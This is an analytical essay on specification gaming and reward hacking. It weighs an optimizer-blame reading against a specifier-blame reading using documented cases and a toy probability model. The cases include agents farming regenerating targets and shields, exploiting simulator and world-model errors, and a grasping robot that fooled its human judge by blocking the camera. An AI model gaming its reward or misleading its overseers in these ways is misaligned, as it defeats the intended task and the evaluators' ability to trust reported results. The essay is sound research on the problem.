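# Specification gaming: a property of optimizers or of the people who specify?

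## The recorded cases and the question they raise

Specification gaming is behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind. They compare it to a student who copies homework answers and gets the mark without learning the material. Machine learning researchers use the term mostly for programs that learn or search, and many of them say "reward hacking" when the objective is given as a reward.

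Animals also game specifications. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from a research center at Georgetown University, describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi that got fish for bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin began storing trash in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces to earn more fish. Machine learning differs, in CSET's account, because the usual design of learning algorithms forces people to write down an objective function, a formula that turns each outcome into a number. Unlike a handler, who can stop giving fish for scraps, a training run that nobody is watching keeps rewarding whatever the formula covers.

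### How an optimizer works on a score

An optimizer is any procedure that searches for behavior or designs that score highly. Two families supply most of the recorded cases.

Artificial evolution keeps a population of candidates, each a piece of data that encodes, for instance, the controller of a walking robot. The program scores every candidate with a fitness function, copies the high scorers, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses the robot's gait as an example. The fitness function measures how far each robot walks before it falls, and the controllers that get farthest become the parents of the next generation.

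Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train an agent, a program that acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. The agent picks its actions by a rule called its policy, and training changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. If an attempt lasts T steps and gives rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_T, training pushes up the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T (many algorithms give later rewards slightly less weight). Anything the designers care about but left out of that sum affects the result only to the extent that it happens to correlate with the reward.

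The sum is one part of the specification, which is everything that defines the task for the machine: the reward or score, the environment with its rules, and the instruments that measure success. The specifier is the person or team who writes or chooses it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, imagine a cleaning robot whose designers reward it for reducing visible clutter. The reward is a formula, perhaps one point for every stray object that disappears from view. The environment is the house, or more likely a simulated house, with its cupboards and its physics. The measuring instrument is a camera and the software that counts objects in the picture.

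Dharna and colleagues point out that a robot like this could put things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. To extend their example, it would score just as well if objects dropped through a hole in the simulated floor or a cloth covered its lens. All three are loopholes, ways to score highly without achieving the true objective, a tidy house. How the specifier patches a loophole depends on where it lies. The cabinets need a new reward formula, the floor a repaired simulator, and the lens a second camera. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the reward or the environment was at fault, but they concede that the boundary is fuzzy because the two define the task jointly.

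The count of visible objects is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the machine optimizes in place of the true objective. Specifiers have decent reasons for using proxies. Some goals are easy to recognize but very rarely reached. An agent that begins with random moves will practically never win a long and difficult game, so if only winning is rewarded, nearly every policy scores zero and the search has no way to rank them. Other goals are hard to put into a formula, and Dharna and colleagues give the example of an appropriately polite tone of conversation. So people reward something they can measure that usually accompanies the goal. This often works, but the cases where it does rarely become anecdotes.

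### The boat race

One frequently cited case comes from a video game and was reported by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI, an AI company, was training reinforcement learning agents on games through Universe, its software for measuring and training AI agents. One of the games was CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most players think the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, with the score as the reward.

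The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, ran into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It did not need to finish the course to score, on average, 20 percent higher than human players.

Clark and Amodei do not say whether those players were racing or trying to score points, so the 20 percent is a poor guide to how the agent compares with a person who plays for score. They do say that the agent's total was higher than anyone can reach by completing the course in the normal way. Racing therefore earned less than circling under this reward, and the difficulty of learning to race does not explain why the agent circled. Some algebra illustrates how this can happen, though OpenAI published no such figures. Suppose a boat that finishes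 the race hits n targets once each, that all targets are worth the same, and that the three in the lagoon come back every s seconds. A boat that circles for t seconds then hits about 3t/s targets. That number grows for as long as the attempt lasts, and it passes n when t exceeds ns/3. A better optimizer would not have fixed this, because it would have found the lagoon sooner.

The cause can be described in two ways. The first is that a search compared routes by score and chose the highest-scoring one, as such a search is meant to do. On this account, another team that trained on the same score would have seen the same behavior in the lagoon. The second is that the team assumed a high score meant racing and did not check. OpenAI took the scoring rule from a game whose makers had human players in mind. Perhaps the team would have discovered the three targets if one colleague had spent an afternoon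 playing only for points.

Both descriptions fit the event, and people who have written about it favor different ones. OpenAI's title attributes the problem to the reward function, which the post calls misspecified. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, has an entry for the same boat race that lists "AI" as the main cause of the risk. The entry uses a standard form with a few fixed options, and it also classifies this laboratory experiment as "post-deployment", so it is weak evidence about the cause, but it does show how easily the same facts can be classified the other way.

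Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviors to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". But they add that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer algorithm would miss, so correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve. If so, a flaw in a specification can have no effect for years, until a stronger algorithm finds it.

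Dharna and colleagues resist assigning blame. They think the agent would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been laid out a little differently or there had been no lagoon, so nobody could have found the problem by studying the reward alone. They acknowledge the temptation to blame the designer, but reply that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. They collect such cases, which is a reason both to give their testimony some weight and to discount it somewhat.

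Some retellings of the race differ from the original account. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent was given a shaping reward for hitting the targets, meaning an extra reward that designers add to make learning easier. In OpenAI's account, by Clark and Amodei, the points were the game's own score. The difference matters for assigning fault, because designing a bad bonus is a different mistake from adopting someone else's score without examining it. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but Clark and Amodei name Universe as the software and never mention Atari. Their first-hand account is the better source on both points.

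Clark and Amodei then proposed remedies. An agent could learn by imitating human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could rate its attempts, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. The agent could instead train on many similar games and infer from them a "common sense" reward in which finishing counts, though they noted that this reward could be wrong in a new setting. They did not report a second run with any of these changes or with a corrected reward, so the best-known case in the field does not show how much extra care would have been enough.

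### Three collections

One boat race could be a fluke, so the argument for taking gaming seriously has always relied on the number and variety of cases. Researchers have collected these cases in three main places, using rather different methods.

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, which is evolution that runs inside a computer. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors of the chosen anecdotes became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2018 and then in the journal *Artificial Life*, with 53 authors (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020). Not all 32 anecdotes are specification gaming. The organizers sorted them into four groups: fitness functions that did not capture what the experimenter meant, bugs in software or hardware that evolution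 exposed, results that went beyond what the experimenter thought possible, and solutions that resemble ones in nature. Only the first two groups are plainly about loopholes. Still, the organizers thought the gap between what people meant to select for and what they did select for was probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, keeps a running list in a public spreadsheet. She started it in 2018 by merging other people's lists, including the anecdotes from digital evolution, and anyone can submit a new example through an online form. She checks entries against the definition and leaves out behavior that is merely odd, so this is the most homogeneous of the three collections. The list began with 30 examples and had around 60 by April 2020. Krakovna later put the number at over 70 in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna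 on the strength of the evidence*. This is consistent with a public copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, which has 74 lines including headings. The increase comes from reports that people sent in or that others had already gathered, so it cannot show whether gaming became more common.

*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, extends the idea of the 2018 paper to machine learning as a whole. Dharna and colleagues posted a call on social media and to their professional networks, and wrote directly to researchers they thought had a story. They collected 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and 10, including the boat race, come from the public record. They left out most staged demonstrations, in which testers build a scenario to see whether a model will misbehave, and kept to surprises that people met while trying to do something else.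 That makes the cases better evidence about ordinary practice. Here too, not every case is specification gaming. The chapter on reward hacking contains 12 of the 26, half about scores and half about environments. Six more concern large language models and related models, and several of those are gaming as well. The remaining eight are about superhuman play in games and about scientific discovery, although a few loopholes turn up there too.

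The three totals cannot be added together because the sources overlap. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organize both papers, Krakovna co-authored the second, and the boat race appears in both her list and *AI Finds A Way*.

The three collections also can't be used to estimate how often gaming happens. In their published call, Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behavior could seem unsafe. A team that foresaw a loophole and closed it before the first run had nothing to send in. So a collection built on surprise consists almost entirely of failures of foresight, whether such failures are common or rare. There is also a bias in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues observe that experimenters usually fix the bug, change the experiment and move on, so many cases never reach print.

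Lehman and colleagues also warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened, and that a loophole looks obvious once someone has described it. They ask for some leeway for the original experimenters, whom they consider well placed to report their own surprise. The experimenters no doubt are, but their surprise shows only what one team did not expect, given its deadlines and testing, and a more careful team might have caught the loophole.

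Opinions differ on why specification gaming happens. On the optimizer reading, it comes mainly from optimization itself and will persist however carefully people write specifications. On the specifier reading, it comes mainly from avoidable flaws in how people write specifications and will fade as people get better at it.

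## What each reading claims, and what would tell them apart

Stated loosely, both readings fit every recorded case, including the boat race, so testing them requires writing out their premises. Each has a weak form that hardly anyone disputes and a strong form that would change what a careful team should expect.

### The optimizer reading

The optimizer reading starts from the premise that a search ranks behaviors by score alone, so a trick that scores 100 beats an intended solution that scores 99. Its other premises are that for nearly every real task, some behaviors score highly without achieving the true objective, and that a search finds more of these behaviors when it has more capacity, more training time or a wider range of actions.

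The weak form of the optimizer reading is that more optimization pressure makes gaming more likely under any specification that has loopholes. The strong form adds that no matter how many loopholes a team closes, others remain and a good enough search will find them, so careful specification can't eliminate gaming. Nearly all of the disagreement is about whether loopholes run out.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues came close to the strong form in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They noted that examples of reward hacking had turned up in many different domains and concluded that it "may be a deep and general problem", but they gave no rate. They believed it would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, by analogy with software. A longer program is more likely to contain a bug, and an agent with more strategies open to it is more likely to have a workable hack among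 them. They thought such problems might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that developers could correct them along the way without much harm.

Some of the causes they listed depend on how strongly the system optimizes. One is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, and its designers reward it for using bleach, strong optimization may produce a robot that pours bleach down the drain. Other causes would affect any optimizer. A robot that sees only part of the office, through an imperfect camera, has no perfect measure of whether the office is clean. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds to the case that the problem is widespread, reporting the Goodhart effect as "a robust phenomenon across a wide range of environments".

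Dharna and colleagues also lean toward the strong form. They doubt that retraining a model after each discovered exploit can reliably prevent the next unforeseen one, and they want developers to distrust a new objective even after extensive experiments. Wang and Huang (2026) go furthest in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, where they call reward hacking "not an engineering failure but a structural inevitability". They assume that the quality of work has several dimensions, that any evaluation captures only some of them, and that the agent responds to the evaluation and has finite resources. From these premises and some further assumptions, they prove that the agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses.

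That conclusion covers more behavior, and milder behavior, than it seems to. An answer that is too long or too flattering counts, because the agent put too little effort into some quality that nobody scored, though most people would not put it in the same class as a boat that never finishes the race. Wang and Huang say one condition under which their result fails is an evaluation that covers every dimension of quality. They consider this technically possible in formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement) but unrealistic for general AI.

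These writers all think that care is worthwhile. Amodei and colleagues recommend testing, formal verification and computer security methods that isolate the agent from its reward signal, but warn that engineers will not catch every bug. Wang and Huang advise developers to widen evaluation where the risk is highest. So the strong claim worth testing is that care can reduce gaming only to a certain level, and that this level is high enough to matter.

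### The specifier reading

On the specifier reading, the search worked correctly and the specification was wrong. This reading depends on three assumptions. The first is that a search given a correct specification produces what the specification's author wanted. The second is that loopholes come from identifiable mistakes, such as an unexamined score, a bonus for the wrong thing or a bug in the simulator. The third is that people can find and remove these mistakes with reasonable effort.

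The weak form of this reading is only that more specification effort reduces gaming for a given task and optimizer. The strong form is that enough effort makes gaming rare on most tasks and keeps it rare as optimizers improve.

Board games are the best evidence for the assumption about correct specifications. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that professional players first took for a mistake. Krakovna and colleagues put this move at one end of a spectrum of surprising ways to score and, at the other, a robot arm that flipped over a Lego block instead of stacking it. The Go move was welcome because the rules of Go define exactly what winning means. Powerful search therefore does not produce gaming by itself. It is unclear how far this extends beyond games, because few other tasks have rules that define success so exactly.

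Two of the clearest statements of the strong form come from people who reject it. Amodei and colleagues describe the view that individual cases have little in common, that bad objectives "reflect failures in competence by individual designers", and that the remedy is to choose a better objective each time. They reply that causes like partial observation recur across tasks, which a case-by-case approach misses. Wang and Huang describe a practical version, in which researchers discover a hack, patch the reward model and repeat, and attribute it to the AI safety literature in general. They name nobody who defends it, and they cite Amodei and colleagues, who had argued against the case-by-case approach ten years earlier.

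Krakovna and colleagues hold the weak forms of both readings, although they blame misspecification and not the learning algorithm. They point out that for someone who only wants to build better learning algorithms, a loophole is a good sign, because the agent found a new way to reach the stated objective. It is a problem for someone who wants the intended task done, such as stacking Lego blocks. They also expect people to make more false assumptions as tasks become too complex to consider in every detail, and they describe many such assumptions as details that never occurred to the designer. They recommend that people's ability to specify tasks keep up with agents' ability to find new solutions. The strong forms of the two readings differ on whether it will.

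### The incompleteness reading

A third position comes from law and economics. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. An ideal contract, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would fix what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Economists have long recognized that people can rarely write one. In the paper's example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

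Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards have gaps for the same reasons contracts do. Designers fail to think of every circumstance, or they think of one and decide that covering it isn't worthwhile. Current learning techniques can't handle some of the rewards designers would like to use. Sometimes a designer leaves a gap on purpose, expecting to revise the reward after learning more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that some misspecification is plain error, like bad drafting in a contract, but they find these cases less interesting. They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

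*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A complete contract for such a model would need to specify the right reward for every pair of input and output. There are too many pairs for that, and even if there weren't, someone would still have to translate human values into a formula.

The incompleteness reading is that no specifier, however careful, can write a complete specification of most real tasks. This is hard to deny, but a gap in a specification isn't yet a loophole, and the contract for peas works well in every week without a hurricane. The reading becomes a claim about gaming only if we add that an optimizer will tend to end up in the situations the specification left out. One reason to expect this is that an agent's own actions partly determine which situations it meets, whereas a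 pea farmer can't cause a hurricane. If an undescribed situation happens to score well, training will push the agent toward it.

The list of reasons also mixes two types of gap. In some cases designers skipped a circumstance to save effort, so a larger budget closes the gap and the specifier reading is correct. In others nobody could have imagined the circumstance, and more time may not help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not estimate how common each type is.

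Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also propose research on machines that could fill gaps in their specifications, rather than just writing longer ones. Human contracts have gaps and mostly work anyway, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A buyer can reject rotten peas even if the contract doesn't mention rot. A machine that filled gaps in a similar way could have an incomplete specification and still not game it, so someone can accept the incompleteness reading and reject the strong optimizer reading.

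### Cause and blame

Much of the argument over these readings is about fault, but knowing what caused the gaming often doesn't settle who is to blame. A team may test for months and still miss a loophole that no reasonable person would have seen. The flaw in the specification is then part of the cause, but nobody is at fault. Another team may write a sloppy reward and see no gaming because its search was too weak to find the loopholes, and that team still deserves some criticism.

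Dharna and colleagues' reply that experienced developers expect loopholes is about blame. It is a limited defense, because a developer who expects loopholes has a reason to look for them. It also doesn't rule out the specifier reading as an explanation of what causes gaming. If most reward functions have loopholes, that may be because most people write them quickly.

Amodei and colleagues reject incompetence as an explanation, but one can agree with them and still hold that gaming falls steeply with effort, since a failure can be avoidable without being negligent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count the decision not to spend more on design among the ordinary reasons for misspecification, and that decision is often sensible. A boat that went in circles in OpenAI's internal benchmark harmed nobody, and the team had little reason to audit the scoring rule beforehand. A team that trains a system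 to run a chemical plant has much more reason to do so, and its record might be quite different. Surprises in low-stakes experiments may therefore be poor evidence of what people achieve when a mistake would do serious damage.

### Why the answer is not a percentage

Gaming needs both a loophole and a search that reaches it, so it makes no sense to attribute, say, 70 percent of a single case to the optimizer and 30 percent to the specifier.

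Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Peter Whidden trained to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage it to explore, he rewarded it for screens unlike those it had already seen. The agent left the starting room and then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passing characters kept producing slightly new pictures. Dharna and colleagues trace this behavior to the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation in the game, and an agent that received raw pixels. Since the behavior would not have occurred without all three, each factor could be given full credit for it, and the shares would add up to 300 percent.

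Geneticists met the same problem when they argued about nature and nurture. According to CfEY's *Genetic Nurture* (2021), the neuroscientist Donald Hebb said that asking which matters more is like asking whether length or width matters more to the area of a rectangle. The geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) makes the argument with bricklayers. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and brick.

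One rectangle's area does not divide into a length part and a width part. But according to Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, differences in area within a group of rectangles can come mainly or entirely from length, or from width. If every rectangle in the group has the same width, all the differences in area come from length.

The answer then depends on the group studied. *Diversity and its causes*, a paper on Lewontin's work, quotes him as saying that any split of variation between genes and environments depends on which of each the sampled population happens to contain. Similarly, if fifty teams use one standard learning algorithm but write their own rewards, the differences in gaming will come from the specifiers. If a laboratory trains larger and larger agents on one fixed benchmark, the differences will come from the optimizer. Both measurements could be correct without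 settling whether the specifiers or the optimizer matter more in general. Perhaps some of the disagreement in the literature comes from different researchers varying different things.

One way to compare the two readings is to change either the optimizer or the specification, keep the other fixed, and see how much the gaming changes. Whidden inadvertently ran a small test of this kind when he raised the threshold for what counted as a new screen. The agent stopped collecting rewards from the animations and began to explore the rest of the map. A small change in the specification therefore removed that loophole for that optimizer, but the test doesn't show whether a stronger agent would have found another loophole under the new threshold.

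### A toy model

A little arithmetic makes the dependence exact. Suppose a specification has N loopholes and a search finds each one with probability p. It misses a given loophole with probability 1 − p, and it misses all of them with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that it finds at least one, and so the chance of gaming, is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Specification effort lowers N, and optimization pressure raises p. The numbers below are invented.

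| Loopholes (N) | Chance of finding each (p) | Chance of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.005 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% |

Closing 18 of the 20 loopholes cuts the chance of gaming from 64 to 10 percent, and so does making the search a tenth as likely to find each one. The bottom row combines the careful specification with a much stronger search, and gaming is more likely there than with the careless specification in the top row. Someone who saw only the top two rows would adopt the specifier reading, while someone who saw only the second and fourth would adopt the optimizer reading.

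The expected number of loopholes that the search finds is N × p, the area of a rectangle with sides N and p. Dividing responsibility for gaming between the two therefore goes wrong in the way Lewontin described. Suppose a task goes from 2 loopholes and p = 0.05 to 20 loopholes and p = 0.5. The chance of gaming rises by 90 percentage points, to nearly 100%. How much of that rise each change accounts for depends on which comes first, and nothing in the situation determines the right order. If the loopholes increase first, they account for 54 points and the search for 36. If the search improves first, it accounts for 65 points and the loopholes for 25.

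The value of p can depend on how many answers a system samples. In best-of-n selection, a simple form of optimization, a system draws n candidate answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit this way depends on how often the exploit occurs and how many candidates the system draws. If one candidate in a thousand uses a particular loophole, the probability that at least one draw includes it is about 0.5 percent with 5 draws, 5 percent with 51 and 50 percent with 693. Those are the three values of p in the table. A larger computing budget is enough to go from the second row to the fourth, with no improvement in the model.

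The model makes strong assumptions, and several of them probably fail in practice:

- It treats loopholes as independent. If one skill opens all of them, such as writing directly to the file that holds the score, the chance of gaming is simply p. Twenty loopholes at p = 0.05 then give 5 percent instead of 64.
- It treats them as equally easy to find. Suppose that two have p = 0.3 and eighteen have p = 0.005. The chance of gaming is 55 percent. Closing the two easy ones brings it down to 9 percent, while closing two of the hard ones leaves it at about 55. So a tester who looks where the optimizer would look gets far more from the same hours.
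- It assumes that a search uses every loophole it finds. A score-maximizing search keeps a trick only if the trick outscores honest work, as circling did in the boat race.
- It allows N and p to move separately. A new tool for the agent may add loopholes and make old ones easier to reach, and one can argue for a long time about whether that is a change in the specification or in the optimizer.

Wahi's work also gives a reason not to count every flaw in a score as a loophole. If a score equals the true value plus a constant, it is wrong everywhere but still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting harder on it does no damage. Errors matter when they favor behaviors that the search can reach. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) reports an experiment that fits this. Pan and colleagues trained agents on hand-built proxy rewards in several environments and found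 reward hacking in five of nine settings, so an imperfect proxy does not guarantee gaming.

The model describes one moment. Over years both N and p would change, and the outcome would depend on which changed faster.

### What each reading predicts

All sides agree that more specification effort reduces gaming and that more optimization pressure increases it, so observing either effect doesn't favor one reading over another. The strong versions of the readings differ on the extent of each effect.

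| What changes | Strong specifier reading | Strong optimizer reading | Incompleteness reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification effort rises, same optimizer | Gaming falls close to zero on most tasks | Gaming falls, then levels off well above zero | Gaming can vanish where rules define success exactly; gaps remain elsewhere |
| Optimizer gets stronger, same specification | Gaming rises under hasty specifications and stays rare under well-tested ones | Gaming rises under both, later under the well-tested ones | Any rise comes from circumstances that the specification left out |
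| A team patches a loophole | After a few patches, new exploits become rare | New exploits keep replacing old ones | New exploits turn up in situations nobody had described |
| Several teams specify the same task | Agents of careful teams game far less | With a strong search, all teams see gaming | All teams leave gaps, though not the same ones |

Dharna and colleagues report that different methods repeatedly arrive at similar exploits. This fits every reading, though it seems to favor the optimizer one. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move fast, and some grew into tall, rigid towers that scored by falling over. Reinforcement learning later produced closely related body shapes in another simulator. Dharna and colleagues reasonably infer that reward hacking does not belong to any particular optimization algorithm. But if two research groups reward forward speed and forget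 to rule out falling, anyone who blames the specification would also expect the same exploit twice. Separating the readings would require giving both methods a carefully tested objective.

Defenders of either strong reading can also explain away evidence against it. They can always say that the testing wasn't careful enough when a well-tested specification fails, or that the search wasn't strong enough yet when no gaming appears. To prevent this, researchers have to measure specification effort (in hours, money or rounds of testing) and optimization pressure (in training steps, model size or number of samples) before they see the outcome. They can then try at least two levels of each, which gives at least four combinations. The boat race covers one combination, and Whidden's Pokémon agent covers two.

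## What the individual cases show about foresight and repair

In most of the well-known cases, a team wrote a specification, an optimizer surprised them, and they changed something and trained again. Nobody set these cases up as experiments on specification effort, but this shared sequence lets us ask the same four questions about each: could someone have spotted the loophole by reading the specification, had researchers already described that type of loophole, what was the patch, and did another exploit follow?

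The two strong readings make different predictions about foresight as well as about patches. If the specifier reading is right, most loopholes should have been visible or familiar, whereas the optimizer reading implies that a good number were neither. Most details of the cases come from Dharna and colleagues, who gathered them from the researchers involved or from interviews and papers, in some cases many years after the event.

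### Loopholes that a careful reader could have spotted

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each step the hiders got a reward of 1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. The hiders had a head start while the seekers could not move.

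In an early version of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the arena had no edge. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders grabbed a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers and ran away backward, so that they always won. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarized OpenAI's own post, describes hiders running off with a box, and only "in rare cases". A tester is much more likely to miss a trick that turns up rarely. Still, someone who read the rules and wondered how to stay out of sight on an endless plane would probably think of running away, and children playing hide-and-seek usually agree on boundaries before they start. The team added walls and a reward of −10 for agents that strayed too far outside an 18-meter square.

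The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (2019) is a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit, and the agents must coordinate to win. To help the agents learn, the designers rewarded damage to enemy units, measured in lost hit points or shield points. One of the game's species, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped finishing off Protoss units and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again.

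Anyone who knew about the shields could have worked this out on paper. Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points (invented figures). Killing it at once earns a reward of 150. Shooting down its shields and letting them regrow k times before killing it earns 150 + 50k, and only the length of the battle limits k. The boat race had the same flaw because its targets kept coming back, and OpenAI had published that example three years earlier.

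Peter Whidden's Pokémon agent stayed near animated water and flowers because he rewarded it for new screens. His program shrank each screen, compared it with the ones it had stored, and rewarded the agent whenever it found no close match, so a new frame of the same animation could count as a new place. Whidden fixed this by raising one threshold. Researchers had also documented this trap, which they call the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined novelty-seeking agent that never leaves a television showing random static. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2017 paper for it, and Baker and colleagues mentioned it by name in 2019, before Whidden's 2024 account.

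These loopholes support the view that specification gaming is a property of the people who specify, because a short checklist would have caught them: can the agent collect the same reward twice, does anything random count as new, can the agent leave? But such a checklist consists of earlier failures, so it grows with every new case, and someone has to work through it for each project, including the many in which no item would have caused trouble.

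### Loopholes that only the right person could see

Martin Riedmiller and colleagues worked with physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center to train a neural network to control a tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. The physicists doubted that this would work. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but it did so with coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team never to use it again, because they feared that something would break. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and the new controller did the job without the strain.

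Reading the reward would not have revealed this problem without knowing what each coil is for. The physicists on the project knew this, so one conversation might have been enough. But no human engineer would have used the coils that way, which is probably why nobody raised it. Lehman and colleagues had described this type of gap in 2018. In one of their cases, evolution designed an optical system that beat earlier designs by a factor of two, with one lens more than 20 meters thick. In another, it produced high-scoring maps of underground rock that, according to an expert, anyone with the slightest experience would know were impossible. Lehman and colleagues conclude that experts find some solutions so ridiculous that they don't think to exclude them. A bigger budget doesn't fix that by itself, though a specifier could spend part of it asking experts what they would never do.

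Jakob Foerster, who also worked with the StarCraft challenge, described another loophole. In the first experiments without the extra reward for damage, the reward went up, and the team assumed that the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the zone in which the learning program controlled them. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought for them rather competently. The flaw was in the software around the game rather than in the reward, since the agents' side really was winning. Only someone who knew how that software treated units outside the zone could have found the flaw without running the experiments. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

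In the third case, nobody wrote a reward formula. Clark and Amodei had suggested human ratings as a remedy after the boat race, and in 2017 an OpenAI team tried something similar. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behavior and picked the one that came closer to the goal, and the program inferred a reward from many such choices. When the task was to grasp an object, the simulated robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The team added visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

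Someone used to working with video might have seen the danger in a single viewpoint. The researchers already knew about the general problem. Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the three people who wrote up the result, had co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a year earlier. That paper warned about robots that judge an office through an imperfect camera. In the grasping task, the human judge had the imperfect view. Knowing about the general problem did not prevent this instance of it, which is some evidence against the hope that wider reading would prevent such failures.

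### Loopholes that few would have foreseen

Once the hide-and-seek arena had walls, the hiders learned over about 25 million games to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million after that, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games, the seekers began to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box from the ramp and ride it to the hiders' shelter, a move the team called box surfing. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted hiding, chasing and forts, but not box surfing. OpenAI acknowledged in its post that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

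Box surfing combines rules that look harmless one at a time. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is on the ground. It can also grab a nearby box and stand on it, and if it does all of this at once, the box moves along underneath it. A person who checks each rule separately will not find this, and checking combinations soon becomes impractical. Ten rules make 45 pairs and 120 triples, while 30 rules make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. The hiders found a different kind of flaw in the physics engine. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

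The timing also matters for testing a specification. A trial run that stopped once the hiders had learned to lock away the ramps, at around 110 million games, would have shown no box surfing, which took more than three times as much training to appear.

It is debatable whether box surfing was a loophole, since the seekers did find the hiders, which is what they were rewarded for. Baker and colleagues treat it as one of six stages of impressive learning, but in the same paper they list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent.

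In the Doom case, no human wrote the rules that the optimizer exploited. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained one neural network to compress images from the shooting game Doom and another to predict what would happen next. A small controller then learned to play inside the imitation of the game that the two networks produced. In early experiments, it found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some attempts. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it, which is impossible in the real game. The controller was exploiting errors in a trained network, so someone checking the code would have found no faulty line.

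Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a controller tends to steer into situations unlike the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. They also pointed out that the controller could read the model's internal state, as if a player could look into the game's memory. That access was part of the written design, so the general risk was foreseeable, but hardly anyone would have predicted the fireballs. Dharna and colleagues describe no repair.

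Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) evolved a physical circuit to produce an oscillator, which turns a steady power supply into a regular wave. They deliberately left out capacitors, the parts that usually set the rhythm, so that evolution would have to find another way to set it. The fitness function rewarded any signal, then a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, then a steady rhythm. The best circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers.

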